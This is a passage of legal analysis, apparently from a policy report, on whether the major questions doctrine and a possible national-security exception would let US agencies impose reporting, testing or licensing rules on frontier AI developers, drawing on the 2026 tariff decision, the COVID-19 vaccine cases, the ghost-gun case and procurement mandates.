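The cases Kavanaugh cited suggest a narrower meaning. They include disputes over travel to Cuba, claims against Iran and the detention of an enemy fighter. He also cited Justice Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, which President Truman lost even though he was fighting a war and argued that the troops needed steel. Jackson wrote that command of the army and navy did not make the President commander of the country's industries. Truman had no statute to rely on, so the case was not about the major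 questions doctrine. But it is the closest historical parallel to a domestic AI rule with a military justification, and it does not favor the government.

### The tariffs and the holding

*Learning Resources* tested the argument on a statute that plainly concerned foreign affairs. In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies under IEEPA over illegal drugs and trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods in response to the drugs, and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner in response to the deficits, with higher rates for dozens of countries. The rates changed often, and by April 2025 the total on most Chinese goods had reached 145%. In practice the President used the tariffs to pressure other governments, as The Regulatory Review notes, which made the foreign-affairs argument plausible.

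Seven small businesses and twelve states sued. The government relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this power does not include imposing tariffs.

The six justices in the majority agreed on several textual reasons for their decision. IEEPA's main provision lists nine verbs but contains no reference to tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading, but the government conceded that the agency may not tax it. The government's reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the same provision covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax.

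Justice Kagan also calculated that the statute authorizes 99 combinations, because its nine verbs apply to eleven kinds of transaction, such as "use", "transfer" and "importation". She found that the 98 combinations other than the one said to permit tariffs raise no revenue and let the President restrict or control foreign commerce, which would make tariffs the "odd man out". Her reasoning helps the cloud identification rule, because a duty to identify foreign customers and report their training runs controls foreign transactions, much as IEEPA's other powers do.

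### What the separate opinions said about the doctrine

Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the sections of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion on the major questions doctrine. In those sections, he cited the government's claims that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion and could support international agreements worth $15 trillion. He thought the doctrine applied with particular force because the power to tax is one of Congress's core powers.

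The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Roberts replied that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in the student debt case. He also noted that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago. Congress can end an emergency over the President's objection only with enough votes to override his veto.

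Roberts gave a more limited answer on foreign affairs. He accepted that the President has some independent power in that area, and that Congress may intend to give him flexibility in many such cases. But the government had conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Roberts concluded that Congress would not give up that power in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Even the three justices who applied the doctrine therefore did not rule out an exception in another case.

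Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine was unnecessary because the government lost on an ordinary reading of the statute. Jackson also relied on committee reports from the time of IEEPA and its predecessor. Gorsuch claimed that Kagan's group had all but adopted the doctrine, and Kagan answered that she had not come to accept it. Barrett wrote separately to reject Gorsuch's strong clear-statement rule, but she too saw no clues in IEEPA that would support tariffs.

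Justice Thomas dissented on a broader theory. By Gorsuch's account, the theory is that Congress may delegate nearly all its powers except the power to set rules for taking away life, liberty or property, and that importing goods is only a privilege. That theory would help the government with foreign trade, but probably not with the licensing rule, because punishing an American company for training a model on its own computers looks much more like a limit on liberty or property.

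### Two versions of the exception

Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Justice Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He thought IEEPA authorized them clearly enough to satisfy the doctrine, partly because President Nixon's lawyers had defended a 10% tariff in the 1970s under the same words in an earlier statute. He also argued that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs, where courts should read statutes as written, without a "thumb on the scale against the President".

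Gorsuch accepted a narrower exception. He agreed that the doctrine does not apply when the President uses only his own constitutional powers, and that it may apply with less force when his powers overlap with those of Congress, as with the army, which Congress raises and regulates and the President commands. But he would not exempt a measure just because it has a foreign-policy purpose.

The two justices disagreed about what the older cases show. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Court upheld a ban on arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and wrote that Congress must often give the President more freedom abroad than at home. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages, even though it found no specific authorization in IEEPA. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004),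 it let the government detain an American who had joined the Taliban, under a statute that authorized military force without mentioning detention.

Kavanaugh pointed out that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine in any of these cases. Gorsuch replied that the Iranian claims and the detention involved the President's own powers, and that the arms statute covered one kind of goods and two countries. *Dames & Moore* is Kavanaugh's best example, because the Court admitted that the statutory text did not fully authorize the President's actions. *Hamdi* is a weaker one, since the main opinion found that Congress had "clearly and unmistakably authorized" the detention.

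Gorsuch also warned that a broad exception might have no limit. He asked whether the cases about climate change and COVID-19 would have been foreign-affairs cases too, since the dissenters in *West Virginia* had described climate change as a cause of mass migration and the collapse of governments, and COVID-19 was a global pandemic. The same problem would arise with AI, because a model that could help someone cause a pandemic threatens every country. An exception based on the seriousness or reach of a danger would therefore cover almost any frontier AI rule.

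Kavanaugh's opinion suggests a limit without defining one. He stressed that IEEPA directly and expressly concerns foreign affairs, and that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. He accepted that a foreign-affairs measure may have large effects at home. On this approach, a statute's subject and a measure's target matter more than the motive. IEEPA and the export-control statute would qualify, but the FTC Act would not. The DPA is harder to place because it serves national defense but mostly regulates American companies.

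Kavanaugh criticized Gorsuch's version as unworkable, since lawyers have never agreed on which presidential powers are "inherent" or "independent". The criticism is fair but matters less for most AI rules, because few people would claim that the President has his own constitutional power to decide which software Americans may sell to one another.

### What the decision left open

*Learning Resources* binds lower courts on whether IEEPA authorizes tariffs but leaves most other questions about the statute open. The majority said it was not setting out the full scope of the power to "regulate" imports, and it declined to speculate about tariffs under other laws. It did not decide whether the drug and trade emergencies were real, or whether a court may review the President's declaration of an emergency.

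It also created no binding rule on the foreign-affairs exception. When the Supreme Court reaches a result without a majority for one line of reasoning, lower courts are supposed to follow the narrowest ground that supports the result. Kavanaugh doubted that Roberts's discussion of the doctrine would qualify. He counted six justices, his own group and Kagan's, who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, and called the question at least open. Lawfare expects the consequences of this three-way split to take years to work out.

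Kavanaugh's count is accurate, but it helps the government less than it seems to. Kagan's group would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs because it does not accept the doctrine in any field, and all three justices in that group still voted against the government. An exception to the doctrine only removes a special burden, so the government still needs a good reading of the statute.

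The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles most trade cases, had also ruled against the tariffs in 2025, relying on the major questions doctrine. Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, found the court's reasoning on the doctrine inadequate and expected the dissent to be a better guide to the Supreme Court's approach, according to Executive Functions' *A Disagreement about the Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*. Kavanaugh followed the dissent and quoted it repeatedly, but the majority did not follow it. An AI case would not normally go to the Federal Circuit, which heard the tariff cases because they concerned changes to the tariff schedule. A developer would usually sue in an ordinary district court, where the Federal Circuit's reasoning is persuasive but not binding.

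The tariff case gives the government little reason to think that a presidential order would fare better than an agency rule. Roberts applied the doctrine directly to the President. Kavanaugh described it as covering the executive branch, and in *Consumers' Research* he had written that a delegation to an executive agency is in effect a delegation to the President. Six justices thus joined opinions that treat the doctrine as covering presidential action, though they disagreed about foreign affairs.

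### The scholarly dispute

Before the tariff case, Meyer and Sitaraman warned in *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine* (2023) that the doctrine threatened the modern executive's authority over foreign affairs. They were most concerned about the president's ability to wage economic warfare, since sanctions rest on extremely broad delegations from Congress. If judges required specific statutory language, a president might lose the power to freeze a hostile government's assets during a crisis.

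In *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine*, Bradley and Goldsmith (2024) thought the danger was smaller. They opposed a general foreign-affairs exception to the nondelegation doctrine, but argued that courts should apply the doctrine less strictly when a statute relates to an area of independent presidential power. They examined several broad statutes on foreign affairs and domestic security and found that the President's own powers could justify only some of them.

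Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both quoted this article and drew on the same page. Gorsuch used it to show that IEEPA has no obvious connection to independent presidential power. Kavanaugh used it to show that IEEPA is about foreign affairs and that presidents have long used such statutes broadly. Both uses are reasonable, because the Constitution may give the President no power of his own in an area where Congress usually delegates broad power.

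The tariff decision does not threaten sanctions as much as some feared. The majority contrasted tariffs with presidents' regular uses of IEEPA, such as blocking diamonds from a rebel group in Sierra Leone and banning dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Kavanaugh objected that Roberts's reasoning would also rule out import quotas, which may affect the economy as much as tariffs do. But Kagan, writing for three of the six justices in the majority, said that quotas fit the statute well.

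Other scholars want an exception for particular subjects. In *Major Questions About International Agreements*, Eichensehr and Hathaway argue that courts should not apply the doctrine to delegations involving international agreements. Congress cannot dictate details that the executive still has to negotiate with another country, and a court that voids an agreement may put the United States in breach of international law. If the United States agreed with other governments to limit large training runs, a rule that carried out the agreement would have a better claim to an exception than the same rule adopted alone. The President would still need a statute to bind private developers.

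Commentary on the Volokh Conspiracy blog sided with Kavanaugh after the ruling, partly because early Congresses often delegated their power over foreign commerce to the President. A 2026 Harvard Law Review note, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, disagrees about recent practice and would apply the major questions doctrine to measures that use security as a reason to restructure the American economy. It distinguishes these from measures that put pressure on foreigners during a particular crisis, such as President Carter's freeze of Iranian assets.

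The note cites cases in which presidents stretched the idea of security to reach domestic goals. In 2018 President Trump imposed steel and aluminum tariffs on security grounds after the Defense Department had disputed that imports threatened its needs. President Biden later blocked a Japanese company's $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel, reportedly siding with domestic political advisers over his National Security Advisor and his Secretaries of State and Defense. These examples weaken the argument from expertise, because the officials with that expertise disagreed with the presidents.

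The distinction is useful for AI, but it would be hard to apply to some measures. Limits on chip exports are meant to slow foreign rivals, but they also affect where companies build data centers. The note cites Meyer and Sitaraman, who doubt that courts are good at separating the foreign and domestic sides of economic policy.

### Exports, foreign customers and domestic safety

If a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, BIS might forbid its developer to send the weights abroad, require a cloud provider to report that a foreign laboratory is training a similar model, or forbid the developer to release the model to customers in Ohio without approval. The danger is the same in all three cases, but the argument for a national-security exception weakens as the rule's target moves from foreign trade to domestic business.

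A license requirement for exporting model weights hardly needs an exception, since the export-control statute already supports it well. If a court found the text unclear, there would still be a strong case for applying Kavanaugh's approach, because both the statute and the rule concern what leaves the country. Gorsuch might be less willing to relax the doctrine, because power over foreign commerce belongs to Congress and overlaps only partly with the President's interest in keeping weapons technology from an enemy.

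The cloud identification rule is also a good candidate for the exception under Kavanaugh's approach. IEEPA concerns foreign threats, and the rule is about foreign customers. It resembles older uses of the statute because its purpose is to find foreign hackers rather than to rebuild an American industry. The identity checks on American customers are a domestic burden, but Kavanaugh would tolerate that side effect. Even if Gorsuch applied the doctrine in full, the rule would probably not raise a major question, so the government may not need the exception.

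The reporting rule is harder to defend on this ground because it covers American developers regardless of their customers' nationality. The government could argue that the President needs to know whether the armed forces can rely on the models they use. That would connect some of the rule's questions, but not all, to his role as commander in chief, and he has no evident power of his own to make private companies hand over test results in peacetime. The government would do better to rely on the text of section 705 and the rule's modest cost.

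The safety-practice rule has almost no basis for an exception. The FTC would be using a consumer protection statute, and the harms covered by that statute need not involve foreign countries. The statute would still be about consumer protection even if the FTC stated in the rule's preamble that unsafe models endanger national security.

Supporters of the licensing rule would press the security argument hardest. They could correctly say that the government knows more than any judge about biological weapons and foreign intelligence services. Some of its evidence would also have to stay secret. But a permanent licensing system would take months or years to set up, so Congress would have time to act, even if it chose not to.

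A temporary order against one model would be easier to defend than the licensing rule. Suppose foreign spies had gained control of a developer's servers and the President ordered the company to disconnect the servers for a week. A court would be reluctant to insist on detailed authorization, and might see an overlap with the President's duty to respond to an attack. The President would still need legal authority over the company. The example offers little support for the licensing rule, which would apply to every frontier model in ordinary times.

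Even if a national-security exception to the major questions doctrine applied, the licensing rule would still fail, because the Defense Production Act's power to "allocate" does not cover approving software under ordinary statutory interpretation.

### Limits on judicial review

A security purpose can also protect a rule by making it harder to challenge in court, though the protection varies widely among the statutes an agency might use.

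The Defense Production Act (DPA) exempts the government from the normal rulemaking procedures of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), though it generally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a regulation. It does not exempt most DPA actions from the APA's separate chapter on judicial review, so a developer could sue the Bureau of Industry and Security over the reporting rule and argue that section 705 of the DPA did not authorize it.

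The President is harder to sue. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that he is not an "agency" under the APA, so nobody can sue him under that act. Some district judges have extended this protection to agencies exercising discretion he has delegated to them. BIS might try that argument, because section 705 gives the power to the President. But plaintiffs can often ask a court to stop officials from carrying out an unlawful order, and the President's role did not prevent the courts from ruling on his tariffs.

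One part of the DPA, section 721, lets the President block foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds and expressly exempts his decision from judicial review. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the exemption covered the President's judgment about the risk but not the procedure he had used, so the company could bring a constitutional claim. The court ruled that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

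The export-control statute gives the agency's rules much more protection from legal challenge. It exempts most of BIS's work from the APA's rulemaking procedures and from the APA's chapter on judicial review, so a developer generally cannot ask a court to strike down an export rule because the agency reasoned badly or skipped public comment. A developer can still bring a constitutional claim, as Bernstein did over encryption software.

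A developer can also argue that BIS acted wholly outside its powers, but the Supreme Court has made such claims very hard to win. In the 2025 nuclear waste case, it explained that they succeed only when an agency exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. The lack of clear authorization is not a specific prohibition. A challenger might therefore have a respectable major questions argument against an export rule but no practical way to raise it.

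The bar on judicial review gives an agency a reason to call a domestic rule an export control. Suppose BIS required a license for every release of a frontier model, on the theory that a foreigner might download it. Developers would answer that a rule on sales within the United States is not an exercise of export-control power, so the bar does not cover it. A court would probably consider that argument, since otherwise an agency could avoid review just by citing an export-control statute. The argument is weaker for open weights, because posting them online makes them available abroad.

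Courts are also reluctant to second-guess a president's finding that an emergency exists. If the President declared a new emergency over foreign misuse of AI, a challenge to the declaration would probably fail. But in the tariff case, the Court did not question the two declared emergencies and still decided for itself which powers IEEPA gave the President to deal with them.

### The Anthropic designation

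The litigation over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how judges handle a security claim about a frontier developer. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

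*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

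Both results fit a familiar pattern. Judges tend to defer to the government's factual prediction that something is dangerous, but are less willing to defer on whether the government has violated someone's constitutional rights. The major questions doctrine concerns the limits of an agency's legal authority, which courts also decide for themselves.

The appeals ruling could help the government defend part of the reporting rule. If a developer's control over a model can be a risk to the military, BIS has a good reason to ask who can change or disable the models that defense contractors use. That would support the link between those questions and national defense under the DPA.

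The ruling is weak evidence about general AI rules, because the designation was a decision about what the government would buy and from whom. Any large customer may refuse a supplier it distrusts, and Congress has specifically authorized agencies to exclude risky suppliers. The difference between buying and regulating is less clear when the government puts the same condition in nearly all its contracts, as it tried to do with COVID-19 vaccination. But designating one company does not control how other developers train or test their models, and the company can still sell to customers outside the government's supply chain. A court could accept everything the Pentagon said about Anthropic and still find that no statute lets BIS license the whole industry.

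## Whether narrow or gradual rules avoid the doctrine

An agency with doubtful statutory authority and no national-security exception could try to make its rule too small to raise a major question. A rule that costs little and covers only a few companies looks less significant than a licensing system. But a court can still reject a modest rule if the legal argument for it would place no limit on the agency's power.

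An agency claims all the power that its reading of a statute would permit, even if its rule uses only a little of it. Suppose BIS read the word "conditions" in Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to let it regulate anyone who runs a large computing cluster, and then required each operator only to name a safety officer. Hardly anyone would mind the burden, but the same reading would support a ban on training, and a court that accepted it for the safety officer would have trouble rejecting it later. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about the government's open-ended reading in the eviction case.

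### A phased rule that failed

In the rule that the Supreme Court partly rejected in *Utility Air*, EPA planned to bring greenhouse gases into its permit programs gradually. For the first half of 2011, only plants that already needed permits for other pollutants would have to control greenhouse gases. From July 2011, a source that could emit at least 100,000 tons a year would need a permit because of those gases alone. EPA said it might lower that threshold from 2013, though not below 50,000 tons, and would revisit smaller sources by April 2016.

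This caution did not save the rule. EPA still read the statute to cover every source above 100 or 250 tons, and it had said it would move as close to those levels as possible. In 2008 it had warned that such a reading would "touch every household in the land". The Court judged EPA by that reading, then held that the agency could not soften the result by changing numbers Congress had written. According to Brookings' *The Supreme Court Rules on EPA Regulations*, Justice Breyer would have let EPA read an unwritten exception into the act. His approach would help an agency that wanted to start small with AI, but it did not win a majority.

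The surviving part was roughly EPA's first stage, which added a duty for plants already in the program. A compute threshold would avoid one of EPA's problems, because none of the older statutes contains a number for BIS to rewrite, but it would not by itself limit the power BIS claims.

### Two vaccine rules

On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked one COVID-19 vaccine rule and allowed another. The decisions are useful for assessing AI rules because the rule the Court allowed was also large and, in one way, stricter than the one it blocked.

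The rule the Supreme Court blocked in *NFIB v. OSHA* came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. It required employers with at least 100 workers to make them either get vaccinated or wear masks and test weekly, and it covered about 84 million people. OSHA relied on a 1970 statute that allows emergency standards when they are "necessary to protect employees" from a "grave danger", including one from "new hazards". The Court held, six to three, that OSHA had probably exceeded its power. According to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report*, a newsletter for state attorneys general, the majority reasoned that the statute covers dangers of the workplace, whereas people can catch COVID-19 anywhere. OSHA had never issued such a broad public health rule in its half century of existence. In a passage quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022), the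 majority warned against letting OSHA regulate "the hazards of daily life" just because people also face them at work.

OSHA had narrowed its rule, but not in ways that mattered under the statute. Exempting small employers reduced the number of people covered, but a worker in a firm of 90 is no safer from the virus than one in a firm of 110. The rule also exempted people who worked entirely outdoors, but OSHA expected only 9% of landscapers and groundskeepers to qualify. The majority said OSHA could still issue targeted rules for jobs that created a special danger, such as research with the virus or work in especially cramped conditions.

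The three dissenters replied that the statute does not require a hazard to be unique to work. OSHA has long regulated fire and faulty wiring, which are dangerous at home too. This is a good textual argument, and the majority never fully explained why a virus was different. But OSHA's reading lacked an obvious limit, since workers also face crime and air pollution on the job.

The rule that survived, by a five-to-four vote in *Biden v. Missouri*, applied to health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. *Statement by CMS Administrator Chiquita Brooks-LaSure On the U.S. Supreme Court's Decision* put its coverage at 10.4 million workers in 76,000 facilities. That is about an eighth of OSHA's total but still a very large number of people, and they could not choose weekly tests instead.

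The health secretary had more favorable statutory text than OSHA. He may issue regulations "necessary to the efficient administration" of his functions, as Justia's *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) quotes the statute. For hospitals and many other facilities, he may also set conditions he finds necessary for patients' "health and safety". His department had used these powers for years to require infection control, but it had never required any vaccination. The majority accepted that the vaccine rule went further than earlier ones, but thought this was reasonable because the department had never faced an infection on such a scale. The secretary's argument was also limited to protecting patients who might catch the virus from the people treating them.

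An agency regulating AI should therefore be able to explain how its statute's subject limits its power. BIS can say that it may ask about models because the defense industry depends on them. If the FTC argued that it could regulate a model because the model might help cause a pandemic, its position would be more like OSHA's. Everyone faces that danger, including people who have never bought anything from the developer, and it is hard to see what that theory would keep a consumer protection agency from regulating.

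### An old gun law and a new product

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the application of a 1968 statute to a product that Congress had not foreseen. The Gun Control Act requires people who make or sell firearms as a business to get licenses, mark the guns with serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. Companies had begun selling kits that people could turn into working guns at home, often without following any of these rules. In 2017 police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing, and in 2021 they sent more than 19,000. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule that covered many kits and unfinished gun frames.

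Justice Gorsuch wrote for a seven-justice majority. The act covers a "weapon" that "may readily be converted" to fire, and someone built a pistol from one popular kit in 21 minutes without having seen the kit before. Gorsuch compared the kit to an IKEA table, which people call a table before they assemble it. The act also treats a starter gun as a weapon, although converting one can take nearly an hour. ATF had regulated some unfinished frames for decades, and even the challengers did not object to that.

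Although Gorsuch favors a strict version of the major questions doctrine, he decided this case by ordinary interpretation and did not demand clear authorization. ATF was adding a product to a system of licenses and background checks that Congress had already built. It also conceded that it could not regulate separate triggers and barrels, or every kit regardless of how much work it needed. When the challengers warned that ATF's reading might turn owners of ordinary AR-15 rifles into owners of machine guns, the government told the Court that it would not.

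Even an agency that claims only modest authority must show that the statute's text supports its rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) contrasts the case with *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), in which the Court struck down ATF's ban on bump stocks, devices that help a rifle fire rapidly. In both cases ATF had applied an old gun law to a new product, but in *Cargill* the Court held that a rifle with a bump stock did not meet the statute's definition of a machine gun.

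*VanDerStok* could also help BIS defend the reporting rule in court. The challengers in that case attacked ATF's rule on its face, meaning in all its applications, so ATF could win by showing that the statute covered at least some kits. If a court used that test for the reporting rule, BIS could win even if a few of the rule's questions exceeded the agency's authority, and developers would have to contest those questions separately. But Gorsuch used the test because the parties had not disputed it. Justices Thomas and Alito questioned it in dissent, and the next challengers will probably do the same.

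### Disclosure instead of approval

Replacing approval with disclosure is the most useful way to narrow an AI rule, because the agency no longer claims a power to stop a release. But a disclosure rule can still be challenged under the doctrine. In 2024 the SEC required public companies to report climate risks, and a group of states argued that it was making climate policy under a statute meant to protect investors. The SEC stopped defending the rule in March 2025, before a court had decided whether it raised a major question. BIS could face a similar objection if it asked about dangers that have little to do with the defense industry. It could reduce the risk by dropping its open-ended power to add questions and by stating in the rule that a report can never be grounds for blocking a model.

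### A high compute threshold

A high threshold mainly reduces a rule's cost. It does little to limit the power the agency claims unless the agency can give a reason, based on the statute, for stopping there. If BIS said only that it wanted to begin with the largest companies, a court could reasonably expect it to lower the threshold later. BIS would do better to argue that it would learn little about the defense industry's needs from smaller models.

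A fixed threshold can also cover more companies over time without BIS changing the rule. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $80 million today and the price of computation halves every two years. In six years the same run would cost $10 million, which many more companies could afford. A rule that was narrow when BIS issued it might look broad to a judge hearing a new company's challenge in 2033. BIS could avoid this by raising the threshold regularly, but then the rule would stop covering models that may be just as dangerous as before.

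### One sector or one hazard

The majority's remarks about targeted workplace rules suggest another approach: regulating AI where an agency already supervises a particular activity. The FDA, for example, has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Its statute lets it require approval for many devices, and in 2022 Congress allowed it to approve in advance a plan for future changes to a device. This is fairly close to licensing, and the statute's text supports it. But the FDA reviews the medical device and its intended use. It does not license the general-purpose model on which the device might run, or a chemist's use of the same model.

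A rule on a single hazard could cover the developer directly. The FTC might require developers to test only whether a model helps people break into bank accounts, a consumer harm much like those it has dealt with before. This rule would be easier to defend than a full safety code because the argument for it would not extend to every danger of AI. But it would not address dangers the FTC had left out or failed to predict.

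### Conditions on federal contractors

The government could also set safety terms in its contracts as a customer. President Biden tried this in September 2021, when he ordered agencies to put a COVID-19 safety clause in many new contracts. The clause required vaccination for employees who worked on a covered contract and for others at the same workplace. He relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the President issue policies he considers necessary to carry out the act. The act's stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of government purchasing, and the administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days of work.

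The Eleventh Circuit ruled against the mandate in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). Judge Grant accepted that vaccination might make contractors more efficient, but wrote that a statement of purpose does not grant power. The procurement laws let agencies specify the function, performance or design of what they buy, and add restrictions only to the extent that they need them or another law allows them. She thought an across-the-board health rule was very different from these project-specific terms and needed clear authorization. *Administrative Law* (2023), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, notes that this extended the major questions doctrine to a delegation to the President. Judge Anderson dissented in part and, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022), objected to the idea that the President must always tie delegated authority to a specific provision.

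The Ninth Circuit upheld the same mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). It held that the doctrine does not apply to the President, who answers to voters more directly than an agency does. It added that the government was acting as a buyer, not a regulator, and that presidents had long used the Procurement Act for wider goals. Several had banned discrimination by contractors, and President Carter had made contractors follow wage and price guidelines to slow inflation.

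*Mayes* is no longer precedent. President Biden revoked the mandate in May 2023, about three weeks after the ruling. A judge then called for a vote on rehearing the case, but on December 28 the court vacated its opinion as moot, without finding any error in it, according to the order published by FindLaw. But the panel's view that the President is exempt is hard to defend after the 2026 tariff case, in which six justices joined opinions that treated the doctrine as covering presidential action. The distinction between buying and regulating is still a serious argument.

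Courts also disagree about how far the Procurement Act itself extends. In *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), another Ninth Circuit panel held that the act did not authorize a minimum wage for contractors, but the Fifth Circuit upheld one in 2025.

For AI, much would depend on what the contract clause covers. An agency that buys a model to analyze intelligence can surely require tests of that model, because it is specifying the performance it needs. A clause covering every frontier model the developer makes, including those it never sells to the government, would look more like the vaccine mandate. The government could go further and require every contractor to use only models from developers that follow the government's safety code, even for payroll. According to the Ninth Circuit, companies with federal contracts employ about a fifth of American workers, so that clause would come close to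 regulating the whole market.

### Guidance and voluntary standards

An agency does not need clear authorization to give advice. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, can publish recommended tests for frontier models, and a developer that ignores them breaks no law. Courts usually will not hear a challenge to guidance that has no legal consequences. An agency loses this protection if it treats its advice as binding, for example by refusing permits to anyone who does not follow it.

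Voluntary standards can still have some legal force. If a developer tells customers that it follows NIST's tests and does not, the FTC can sue it for deception. The agency brought similar cases against many companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary program for transferring personal data from Europe. Developers that make public promises under the White House Accord could face such claims too, if the promises were specific enough and mattered to consumers. The FTC would be using a familiar power, without needing to claim authority over AI safety. But a developer can avoid this risk by making no promise, or a vague one.

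### From reporting to licensing in stages

Suppose BIS starts with the reporting rule in 2027 and adds one requirement each year. Under that rule, developers have to report their training runs and the results of any safety tests they have already conducted. Most of this fits section 705 of the DPA, and the rule probably does not raise a major question.

Suppose BIS ordered developers in 2028 to run a fixed set of tests and report the results. If this cost 15 developers $10 million each per year, the total would be $150 million a year, still well below the cost of the overtime rule. But the legal risk would rise, because section 705 does not clearly cover tests that developers have not already run. A court could rule against BIS on an ordinary reading of the statute, without reaching the major questions doctrine.

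In 2029, developers must submit their results 60 days before releasing a model. This lets BIS keep a finished model off the market for the first time, though BIS might describe it as a reporting deadline. This is the largest increase in legal risk. For a model that would earn $20 billion a year, the wait delays about $3.3 billion in sales. Congress has created waiting periods when it wanted them. For example, a 1976 statute requires companies planning large mergers to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, but Section 705 contains no similar requirement.

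In 2030, BIS gives itself the power to extend the wait until it is satisfied with the results, so a developer now needs its approval to release a model, whatever BIS calls the process. In 2031, BIS applies the same system to training, which completes the licensing rule. These last two stages greatly increase the rule's effects and make it almost certain to raise a major question, but BIS had already gone beyond its statute by 2029.

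An agency's history helps it defend a rule, as it did in *VanDerStok*, but only if the agency has used the same kind of power before. Two years of collecting reports would not give BIS a precedent for delaying releases. Proceeding in stages could even hurt BIS. If officials described the 2027 rule as a first step toward licensing, developers would quote them in a challenge to that rule, and a judge might consider the whole plan.

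Proceeding in stages has one practical advantage. If BIS issues each requirement as a separate rule with its own justification, a court can strike down the waiting period and leave the reporting requirement in place.

### What narrowing costs in safety

After *Utility Air* narrowed EPA's rule, the agency could still regulate the large plants that produced about 97% of the emissions it had wanted to cover. Frontier AI is concentrated too, so a rule for 15 companies might cover nearly all the largest training runs. That would protect the public less than covering nearly all emissions does, because one dangerous model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 14 developers test their models for help with biological weapons and the 15th does not, a terrorist can use the 15th developer's model. A contractor clause would not cover that developer if it sold nothing to the government, and a voluntary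 standard would not cover it if it declined to take part.

The reporting rule gives a company that fears bad publicity or a lawsuit a reason to test less, because BIS can ask only for the results of tests that developers have already run. Even honest reports would not let BIS stop a release, but they might warn the government in time to prepare for an attack or give Congress the evidence it needs to pass a law. A narrow rule is a reasonable choice if the alternative is a broad one that a court suspends before it takes effect, but it is a poor substitute for the power to act on the reports.

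### Whether companies that favor regulation would sue

The large developers have little reason to sue over the reporting rule. Complying would cost them almost nothing compared with their revenue, and a lawsuit would look bad after they promised the President outside audits. But a company that favors regulation may still fight a particular measure. Anthropic supported California's 2025 frontier AI law and also sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

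A rule may be challenged even if many of the companies it regulates accept it. In *West Virginia*, several large power companies sided with EPA, while coal companies and states brought the challenge. In the Georgia case, seven states sued over the vaccine clause, and a construction trade group joined them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief on their side, according to its *Georgia v. Biden* (2022) page. A trade association can generally sue if a single member has standing, even if other members support the rule.

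The Supreme Court has also made it easier for a regulated company's suppliers to sue. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge EPA's approval of California's emission rules for carmakers because cleaner cars would reduce fuel sales. A chipmaker could make a similar argument against the licensing rule if the rule led to fewer training runs and therefore fewer chip orders.

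A narrow rule reduces the number of parties with both a reason and a right to sue. The reporting rule would not cost a chipmaker any sales or a state government any money. A broad contractor clause would again give states a reason and a right to sue, because they and their universities also compete for federal contracts.
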